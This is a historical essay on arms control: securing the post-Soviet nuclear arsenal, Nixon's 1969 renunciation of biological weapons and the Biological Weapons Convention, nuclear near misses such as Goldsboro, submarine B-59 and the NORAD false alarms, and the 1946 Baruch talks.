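The same political change nearly put the Soviet arsenal in the wrong hands. On 18 August 1991, hard-line officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link to his briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was among the plotters, had one of the other two briefcases. The coup collapsed three days later. Nobody is known to have tried to launch anything, but until then it was unclear who, if anyone, had lawful control of the largest nuclear arsenal in the world.

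In December the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia and three other new countries.

| Country | Long-range warheads in 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warheads left for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | About 80 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

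Smaller tactical weapons were a more urgent problem because they were easier to steal. Gorbachev's promises of October 1991 gave the army a reason to collect them, and by May 1992 it had moved the weapons in the three countries to Russia.

Fissile material was harder to protect. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities, guarded borders and fear of the secret police more than on careful record-keeping, and staff at many plants did not know exactly how much uranium or plutonium they had. Guards and scientists were now going unpaid. In late 1991 two American senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which continued for two decades, bought secure railway wagons and containers for warheads, and paid contractors to destroy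 missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. It also helped fund a secure store for Russian plutonium and civilian work for weapons scientists.

In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected warehouse in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. It was enough for more than twenty bombs by the IAEA's measure. Far more uranium was still in Russia. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, an American physicist, had suggested to a Soviet official that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons from about 20,000 warheads. The fuel met about half the needs of American nuclear power stations and earned roughly 17 billion dollars. Von Hippel and colleagues think the sales and the plutonium store may have kept bomb material off the black market.

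The break-up also left START I without one of its two parties. On 23 May 1992, the United States and the four new countries signed a protocol in Lisbon under which all four took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states as soon as possible.

Ukraine hesitated the longest. It had the missiles on its soil, and its engineers might eventually have found a way around the launch codes, which Moscow still controlled. Its parliament wanted compensation and protection against Russia. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Russia would supply reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, and that the United States would help pay to dismantle the missiles. That December, in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect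 Ukraine's borders, and START I finally came into force. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, eighteen years after the last warheads had left Ukraine.

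## The case for renouncing a weapon: biological arms from 1969 to 1975

In November 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons and asked for nothing in exchange, unlike Ukraine, which gave up the warheads on its soil in return for reactor fuel, money and promises about its borders. No treaty required the United States to act, it did not wait for the Soviet Union, and its Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the decision. Britain had already largely ended its offensive work by the late 1950s, with less publicity. Some people conclude that a government can abandon a whole class of weapon, even alone, once its leaders see that the weapon adds little to their own strength and that keeping it encourages other countries to copy them.

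### The American programme and its critics

The American programme began during the Second World War. By the 1960s its scientists worked at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the army tested agents at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and in the Pacific. A plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas could make the agents in bulk. The weapons included lethal germs, crop diseases and "incapacitants", which were meant to make people ill for days but normally kill no more than 1 or 2 per cent. Living agents decay, so the army had to keep renewing its stocks. Replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus that ruins grain, cost $800,000 a year, according to the National Security Council's 1969 staff paper *U.S. Policy on CW–BW*.

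American stocks of lethal agents were small. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) cites a 1970 inventory that included 220 pounds (100 kilograms) of anthrax, enough for the attack on Washington that the Office of Technology Assessment later projected. Yet the admiral who spoke for the Joint Chiefs in 1969 told colleagues that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal germs.

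Much of the public anger was about chemicals rather than germs. In Vietnam, American forces sprayed herbicides and used thousands of tons of tear gas, much of it to drive enemy soldiers out of cover and into gunfire. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after a nerve gas test. Officials and newspapers grouped chemical and biological warfare together as "CBW", so each scandal also damaged the germ programme. More than 5,000 scientists signed a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012).

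The United States also stood apart from its allies in law because it had not joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol prohibited the use of gas and germs in war but did not stop countries from acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). American diplomats had pressed for the ban on gas, but the Senate had not approved the Protocol when President Truman withdrew it from consideration in 1947. By September 1969 it had 84 parties, including every other nuclear power (Meselson, 1969, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had helped to gather the scientists' signatures and knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from the university.

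### Four options for the president

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, expected the criticism to get worse and asked for a review on 30 April 1969. On 28 May Kissinger ordered one in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which covered the foreign threat, the uses of the weapons, research and the Protocol. The Pentagon was late with its share of the work, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

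The officials gave Nixon four choices on biological weapons.

| Option | Argument for it | Argument against it | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal germs | Deters a germ attack, or answers it in kind | Retaliation would be slow and its effects uncertain | Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only incapacitants | Could disable the defenders of an island without destroying it | Useful only in a first strike on a weak enemy | At most the Joint Chiefs |
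| Research for both attack and defence | Production could start quickly in a war | Political cost for weapons of doubtful use | At most the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | Meets the threat, and allows support for a British draft treaty | Defences are hard to test without weapons | Laird's office and the other agencies |

Kissinger discussed these options with the Joint Chiefs' representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, on 30 October. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record several weak answers. When Kissinger asked why the United States would need germs if it had already used nuclear weapons, Vannoy said that it would depend on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. When asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe, he replied that the population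 could be prepared.

Retaliation in kind was the hardest part of his case to defend. Even after detecting a germ attack and tracing its source, the United States would have to wait for its own germs to incubate in the enemy's population. Nuclear missiles could do the same damage within an hour.

Vannoy's best argument was that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Nobody at the meeting answered him. His point weakens 1969 as a model for disarmament in general, since it means that the United States was able to renounce biological weapons because it was keeping nuclear weapons, which were worse.

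### Meselson's argument about imitation

While the review was under way, Meselson wrote in his September paper that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill populations over several thousand square miles. An attacker could choose among many diseases or mix them, which would defeat vaccines, and nobody had a reliable way to detect a cloud of germs in time. But American nuclear forces could already destroy an enemy's population, so the United States would lose nothing by giving up the option of using lethal germs first. "Our major interest is to keep other nations from acquiring them," he wrote.

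That interest was pressing because germ weapons able to threaten a large city were much simpler and cheaper than nuclear ones. Even if the new Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded, a country without nuclear weapons could still get a strategic weapon this way. Meselson believed no such country had yet done so, and that American testing and production had created uncertainty about US intentions. At the October meeting, everyone agreed with Kissinger that a country could build a biological weapon before a nuclear one.

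Suppose that the weapons are worth V to a government that has them, and that n other countries might copy it. If it renounces them, each of those countries becomes less likely to build its own, by a probability d, and each new holder would cost it H. Renouncing the weapons pays when

n × d × H > V

If there are ten possible imitators and H is ten times V, d only has to exceed 1 per cent. American nuclear forces made V small, so Meselson only had to show that American restraint would have a small influence on other governments. For a country with no nuclear weapons and a powerful enemy, V is larger and the answer may be different. The same may be true for AI or any other technology that its holders find very useful.

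Meselson's paper recommended only a binding promise not to use the weapons first, but others were already going further. On 25 July Meselson had co-chaired a meeting of scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts in Massachusetts, which Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff attended. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, wrote to Kissinger about it a month later. James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested that the United States ban its own use, manufacture, stockpiling and research, but keep the right to answer a germ attack by other means. The president's scientific advisers had separately recommended that he renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy the stocks.

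### The decision of 25 November 1969

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, set out the orders the same day. The United States renounced all biological warfare, lethal or not, even in retaliation, and told the Pentagon to propose how to dispose of its biological weapons. It would continue biological research only for defence, such as vaccines and safety measures, and would support the principles of the British draft treaty. But Nixon accepted part of the Joint Chiefs' point about testing, and let scientists study "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that they needed to understand to design defences.

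The same memorandum kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, which helps show which reasons mattered. Meselson had warned that chemical weapons might also spread to countries without nuclear arms, and the public was at least as angry about gas as about germs. But nerve gas had military advantages that germs lacked: it acts quickly, it can be aimed at troops, and an army that can reply with it forces the enemy to fight in the same clumsy suits and masks. The fear of imitation therefore seems to have mattered mainly because the military value of germs was already low, and seems not to have been enough by itself to make Nixon give up a weapon that his commanders expected to use.

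The politics were easy too. Biological research cost about $20 million a year, and Laird, whose department would lose the weapons, supported the change. Kissinger told Meselson by telephone that evening that they had done it quietly, which made it hard to mobilise objections. Nixon expected praise and got it. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, noted in his diary that the president thought the decision "gives our house liberals something to think about". Wampler observes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, though both would probably have included a decision to scrap the country's missiles.

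The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. The Pentagon planned to halve its biological research budget and hand the laboratories at Fort Detrick and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. But the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept some agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, against the president's orders. A Senate committee held hearings on the cache in 1975. Even a government that had sincerely renounced the weapon, and had no inspectors to deceive, failed to eliminate all of it.

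### Toxins and the question of where to stop

Within weeks, officials were arguing about whether to class toxins as chemicals, since toxins do not multiply as germs do. That classification would let the United States keep its 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that causes temporary illness. Both Guhin and the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, thought that toxins were chemicals.

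In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) told Kissinger that the government should base its decision on what it wanted to achieve, not on how toxins were defined. As battlefield weapons, toxins were inferior to the nerve gas it already had. Many acted slowly, none worked well through the skin, and a mask alone gave good protection. Future toxins might cover the same area with less weight, but he thought this a modest gain for an army using thousands of tons of munitions a day in Vietnam. A poorer country would gain far more from a light, cheap weapon that could kill a city's population, and might feel less shame about using a toxin than a germ.

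Meselson also thought a toxin programme would undermine the November decision, and he quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that the president could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". To make toxins, the army would need to keep Pine Bluff running and Fort Detrick secret, so foreign governments would have no reason to believe that the germ work had stopped. If the United States gave up toxins too, advocates of biological weapons in other countries could no longer argue that the Americans were doing the same thing.

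The Joint Chiefs wanted the option of making toxins by biological or chemical methods. On 20 February 1970 Nixon renounced both methods and limited military work on toxins to defensive research. The wider ban was easier to explain and to believe, and the military lost little by it.

### Whether the weapons were really useless

The National Security Council summary of October 1969 said that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility" because they were unreliable, hard to control and slow. If this was right, Nixon gave up almost nothing, and his decision proves little about whether governments can give up weapons that work.

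The field trials of the 1960s suggest otherwise. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, describes the programme as having "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, just as Nixon ended it. In 1965 American forces ran a series of trials in the Pacific called Shady Grove. Deseret News' *The Pentagon described the 12 tests as* lists live bacteria that cause Q fever and tularemia among the agents used in those trials, and a toxin in a 1968 trial in the Marshall Islands. The Department of Defense's *Shady Grove* (2001) gives the purpose as learning how vulnerable American warships were, but measuring how well germs reach a ship is also useful to an attacker.

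Other trials used substitutes for the real biological agents. PBS reports that material from one release travelled about 1,200 miles, and that the army considered such tests proof that an attacker could cover large areas of the country. In 1966 testers dropped light bulbs filled with bacteria onto New York subway tracks, and passing trains spread the contents.

These trials are good evidence that germs could reach a great many people, but weaker evidence of what would happen next. Researchers could use a stand-in to map a cloud's path, but not to learn how many people would fall ill, and no trial over open sea could show them how an outbreak would spread through a city. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, told the October meeting that there was little data for judging germ weapons even in an attack on an island. Vannoy, who wanted to keep germ weapons, admitted that incapacitants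 would kill some children and old people.

Most of the disagreement over whether germ weapons were useful disappears once the purpose is specified. They were probably very good at killing civilians but poor at winning battles. The United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads for killing civilians and better weapons for battle. A small state with neither might have judged the same trials very differently, which gave Washington a reason not to publicize the results. Calling the weapons unreliable in public was partly true, and it was also the most helpful thing to say if the aim was to discourage other states from acquiring them.

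### From the British draft to the Convention

Britain had submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons to the disarmament conference in Geneva in July 1969 and revised it in August. The draft's main innovation was to leave chemical weapons for later. Most governments disliked this, and the Soviet Union proposed banning both together. The British worried that including chemical weapons, which armies valued and had used on a large scale, would delay an agreement on biological weapons for years.

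After Nixon's decision, the United States supported the British approach. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Senate approved neither the Convention nor the Geneva Protocol in Nixon's first term, as the State Department notes, partly because of a dispute over whether the Protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides used in Vietnam. It approved both in December 1974, and the Convention came into force on 26 March 1975.

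Under Article I, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep two kinds of thing:

- biological agents or toxins, however made, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes;
- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

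The first part defines the ban by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs, because doctors and vaccine makers need most of them. A laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify keeping 100 kilograms. Since there is no list, the ban also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. The words about toxins close the gap that American officials had argued over two years earlier, and "never in any circumstances" rules out retaliation in kind, a right many governments had reserved under the Geneva Protocol.

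The weakness of this wording is that so much depends on intentions. Someone who found 100 grams of anthrax, the amount the CIA had kept, could not tell from the quantity alone whether it was for a vaccine or an assassination. The American consultants of 1946 had hoped to avoid this problem for nuclear weapons by forbidding national uranium mines, but a similar ban on growing microbes was impossible because hospitals and breweries grow them too.

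Article I also leaves out research. The British draft would have prohibited research aimed at production, and an American official warned in October 1969 that studying offensive methods for defence would be inconsistent with that draft. The final text avoids the conflict by banning development but not research, though it does not define the boundary between them. Wampler thinks American defensive work of this kind helped persuade the Soviets that the United States had never really stopped its offensive work.

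### Why there were no inspectors

The Convention has no inspection body. A party that suspects another can consult it, or complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate. Any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself, the weakness that Baruch had wanted to remove in 1946. The British draft would have let a country that believed it was under germ attack complain to the UN secretary-general, but the superpowers left this provision out.

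American officials knew that without inspections they could not verify a ban. Vannoy told the October meeting that the United States had "zero capability" to discover whether another country could produce biological weapons unless inspectors went there. Kissinger added that only an obtrusive inspection would show whether a plant was making germs for war. It was even harder to tell from outside whether the work was offensive or defensive. When Kissinger asked whether such visits would bother the United States, the State Department's Ronald Spiers said there would be complications. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory since the 1940s, so insisting on them would probably have prevented a treaty.

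The United States could accept an unverified treaty because it was going to disarm anyway. Richard Pedersen, also of the State Department, pointed out that after a unilateral decision, the government could support a treaty for whatever benefits it brought. Even if half the signatories cheated, the United States would have given up nothing more by signing, and the other half would have fewer weapons than before. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent.

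This reasoning is sound for a country that has already decided to do without the weapon, but less comforting to a neighbour with no nuclear arms, whose safety depends on others keeping the promise. It also meant the Soviet Union could sign without giving anything up, and it went on to build a much larger secret programme than the one Nixon had closed.

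## The case that survival was luck

Some scholars and former officials think the world avoided a nuclear war by luck, though most explanations give somebody the credit. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war in 1962. General Lee Butler, who commanded America's long-range nuclear forces in the early 1990s, credited skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected that the last had contributed most.

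According to Weiner (2023), the usual accounts treat deterrence as a system that fails "safe", in which calm people and reliable equipment prevent disaster whenever something goes wrong. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that disaster was sometimes avoided by coincidence.

Testing whether survival was luck requires a narrow definition of luck. A dangerous incident ends safely by luck when the outcome depends on something that no safeguard controlled. A lock that holds only because of how the wreckage fell meets this definition, but a lock that holds because engineers built it to withstand a crash does not, even if every other lock has failed.

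### Two bombs at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

The crew had left both bombs set to "safe". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes an analysis that engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, finished within weeks. It found that the aircraft's break-up had pulled out pins that normally came out only when the crew meant to drop a bomb, and that both weapons had begun the sequence that leads to an explosion. One landed intact, and only its arming switch, still at "safe", kept it from exploding. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage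 switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. By his count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The journalist Eric Schlosser found Jones's memo while researching a book on nuclear accidents (Connecticut Public, 2013).

The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never switched on the high-voltage battery. Hitting the ground turned its arming switch from "safe" to "armed", but also broke the electrical contacts that the bomb needed to explode. Sandia's analysis contradicts The Independent's report that both bombs were armed as they fell.

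A safety switch worked on the first bomb. But on the second bomb, the crash turned the same kind of switch, and nothing in the design ensured that this would happen only to a bomb too damaged to explode. McNamara said the country had escaped "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross".

Goldsboro is the best documented near miss because engineers could examine the bomb parts. It is weaker evidence about the risk of war, because an explosion in North Carolina would have started one only if someone had mistaken it for an attack. Sandia had raised that possibility in a 1959 study.

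### The captain of B-59

On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping practice charges to make the submarine B-59 surface, and their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, could not reach Moscow and furiously ordered his crew to make the torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after consulting two other officers, one of whom was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

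Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the most dangerous moment after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft were flying 20 or 30 metres above it with searchlights on and firing their cannon nearby. Savitsky, the captain, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back before his order reached the torpedo officer.

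Ketov, who was not on board, gave this account in an interview with the National Security Archive fifty years later. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov described the aircraft and the captain's shock, but not his own part or any order about a nuclear weapon. Two other officers from B-59 also recalled the order but had not seen what happened on the tower. Peace News interprets their accounts as agreeing with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was still underwater. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Savitsky gave such an order, but poor evidence about what stopped him.

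Whether B-59 counts as luck depends on which witness is right. Peace News says that Savitsky, the captain, needed the consent of the other two senior officers to fire. If so, Arkhipov's objection was a safeguard that worked, although as chief of staff he could have been aboard only one of the four submarines. But if Savitsky didn't fire because a man on the stairs delayed him, no safeguard was responsible.

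There may have been another check. According to the National Security Archive, the officer in charge of the torpedo's security on another of the submarines warned his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. That rule would have protected the American ships only if the crew of B-59 had obeyed it while out of contact with Moscow and believing they were under attack.

### False attacks

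At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way. Colonel William Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from a colleague's memoir.

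Software that simulated a Soviet attack had got from a test into the live warning display. Many accounts blame someone for loading the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the false attack was convincing because it had the pattern officers expected of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles.

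The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that officers had noticed contradictions within a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown wrote in his memorandum, in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's version is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm for a president who could check it, though he had an interest in defending his department.

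Luck explains less here than at Goldsboro or on B-59, because designers had provided separate satellites and radars so that officers could compare them. Those officers also had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) found that between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four incidents reached the next level, which brought in more senior officers, and none had ever reached the last, which brought in the president. One of the four began when a falling rocket body appeared on radar to be a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom found the phone call about it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes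 he thought were left.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to war. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is premature but still far from launching an attack.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors, but in his later account he phoned them to report a malfunction.

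Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the General Staff and the political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and several minutes later the ground radars would have found nothing. His judgement therefore mattered less than it does in the popular story. It still mattered, because those minutes would have been frightening for a government that had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, believing it was a spy plane. No safeguard ensured that the officer on duty would be sceptical of the new system.

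Russia had a similar scare after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995 its radar crews detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The danger is harder to establish than the failure to pass on the notice. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin ever considered a launch, and a single rocket at a time of good relations was an unlikely way for a war to start.

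### Doubts about Able Archer

In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. In its scenario, Soviet troops crossed into West Germany and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink* presents the usual view, that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and that the danger was greater than at any time since 1962. When Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, learned that Soviet forces had gone on alert, he chose not to raise the American alert. If the usual view is right, his restraint may have prevented a war, and no procedure had required it.

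*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) disputes this using archives from across the former Soviet bloc. Accounts of the scare rely heavily on Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Miles found that RYaN was still little more than a research project in 1983, and that Soviet bloc officials observed the exercise calmly. In July 1981, Yuri Andropov, who was then head of the KGB and had become Soviet leader by 1983, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles accepts that many Western documents describe a near miss, but argues that they are wrong about what Moscow thought.

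Soviet records are better evidence of Soviet fear than Western officials' guesses, so Able Archer now looks like the weakest of the famous cases. But Andropov's 1981 remark does not prove what he thought two years later, after relations had worsened, and files shared with allies may not record what Soviet generals privately feared. Perroots could not have known that the danger was small. His decision was sensible either way, but it probably did not prevent a nuclear war.

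### Sagan's test of two theories

Even if half of these stories are doubtful, the rest need an explanation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly secret American records to explain why such incidents kept happening. He compared high reliability theory, which came from studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984.

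| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can good organisation prevent serious accidents? | Yes | Not in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled |
| Do backups make a system safer? | Yes, they make up for parts that fail | Often not, because they add hidden connections |
| How well do people learn from mistakes? | Well, through training and honest review | Badly, because they have reasons to hide or excuse them |

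Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Missile warning systems are both, since they link computers, satellites and radars on several continents and give a president only minutes to decide.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war fits either theory, because normal accident theory predicts that such disasters will happen eventually, but not that they will be frequent. Sagan therefore looked for smaller failures, about which the theories make different predictions. American nuclear forces were a favourable case for high reliability theory because they had plenty of money, strict discipline and a strong incentive to avoid accidents. Yet he found near-accidents that nobody outside the military had known about. In *Limits of safety*, he summarises the causes as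 hidden connections, tight coupling and the narrow interests of the people who should have learned from these incidents.

The way backup devices fail helps to explain the first of these. Suppose each of two safety devices fails once in 1,000 accidents. If they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. But if one accident in 10,000 is a kind of crash that defeats both, they will fail together about a hundred times as often as a designer who assumed independence would expect. At Goldsboro, the bomber's break-up defeated several devices at once.

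A safeguard can also cause an alarm by itself. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD, which had no display of what it was sending out, told bomber command that it saw no missiles. Three days later it ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and another false alarm sent the crews back to their aircraft.

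The Air Force kept a B-52 in the air near its radar base at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the base fell silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had merely lost contact. But the aircraft carried hydrogen bombs, and in January 1968 one crashed near the base. A nuclear explosion there would have destroyed the radar and looked very much like the attack that the crew was meant to rule out. After the crash, which came seven years after Goldsboro, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

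Defenders of the system can point out that it learned. After the false alarms of 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of every message it sent. It had already become more careful about launching fighters. Sagan's method is also limited, because an organisation that handles thousands of weapons for decades will have some frightening incidents even if it is very safe, and a historian who searches its files for them will find them. His evidence is much stronger on how failures happen than on how often they would lead to war.

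Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, are sceptical that lessons from high-reliability organisations apply to complex, high-risk systems. An aircraft carrier's crew launches planes every day, so it can practise almost everything it will have to do. Nobody has practised responding to a real nuclear attack, and handling a false alarm in a calm month is imperfect preparation for handling one during a crisis. Sagan similarly argued that officers might have reacted more nervously to the false alarm of November 1979 if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles or relations had been worse.

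### Overconfidence in control

Pelopidas is more concerned with what leaders do if they fail to recognise luck than with how often it intervened. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, and treats France as a particularly acute case. A president who believes that his predecessors managed the Cuban crisis skilfully may start a similar confrontation, expecting to manage it too. The mistake is easy to make because the result is the same whether a crisis ended through luck or skill, and no crisis has ended in nuclear war for leaders to learn from.

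American officials made a similar mistake about weapons safety. In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in the newest type of bomb "approaches zero". A bomb of that type fell on Goldsboro less than three years later. In the late 1960s the government set a formal limit of one in a million on the yearly chance of an accidental explosion across an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. By the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not calculate whether some weapons met that limit in a crash or a fire. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were enough, because no weapon had yet exploded by accident.

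After the 1980 false alarms, Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another, and he wanted people to be able to overrule the computers. He also assured Carter that with such safeguards there was "no chance" of an irreversible step. The evidence from NORAD supports his trust in people who have time to compare several sensors, but it does not support "no chance". People can also need overruling, as the captain did on B-59.

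## Whether the 1946 proposals could have succeeded

The 1946 talks may have been the best chance to avoid a nuclear arms race that the world may have survived only by luck. That summer the United States had about half a dozen bombs, no other country had any, and both superpowers said they wanted atomic energy used only for peace. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the talks, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that Washington had too few bombs to hide a significant number. A promise to scrap them would therefore have been easier to check than at any time since.

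Some people think better terms or a better negotiator than Bernard Baruch could have stopped the superpowers from building their nuclear arsenals.

### Stalin's bomb and Stalin's cables

The United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The next evening Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist directing the Soviet bomb project, to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest way. In Kurchatov's notes of the meeting, which the Cold War International History Project (1994) published in translation, Stalin also talked of giving the scientists cars and country houses. He had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he had committed to the bomb well before Baruch or Andrei Gromyko proposed anything.

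Stalin also had some of what the Americans were offering. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Kurchatov's team based their own on it. The design was no use without plutonium, though, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that in 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build an experimental reactor. American help with their plants would have been useful, but under the American plan an international authority would have owned those plants, so the help would not have given Stalin a bomb.

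Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, expected the Soviets to refuse even before Baruch had presented his terms. On 28 April, Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, reported no Soviet reaction to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. He predicted that Moscow would welcome a plan only if it gave the Soviet Union full technical data without any supervision, and thought the Soviet leaders were probably confident that they could wait for their own bomb. He was right that they would wait, but a little over six months later Stalin approved a public call for inspectors.

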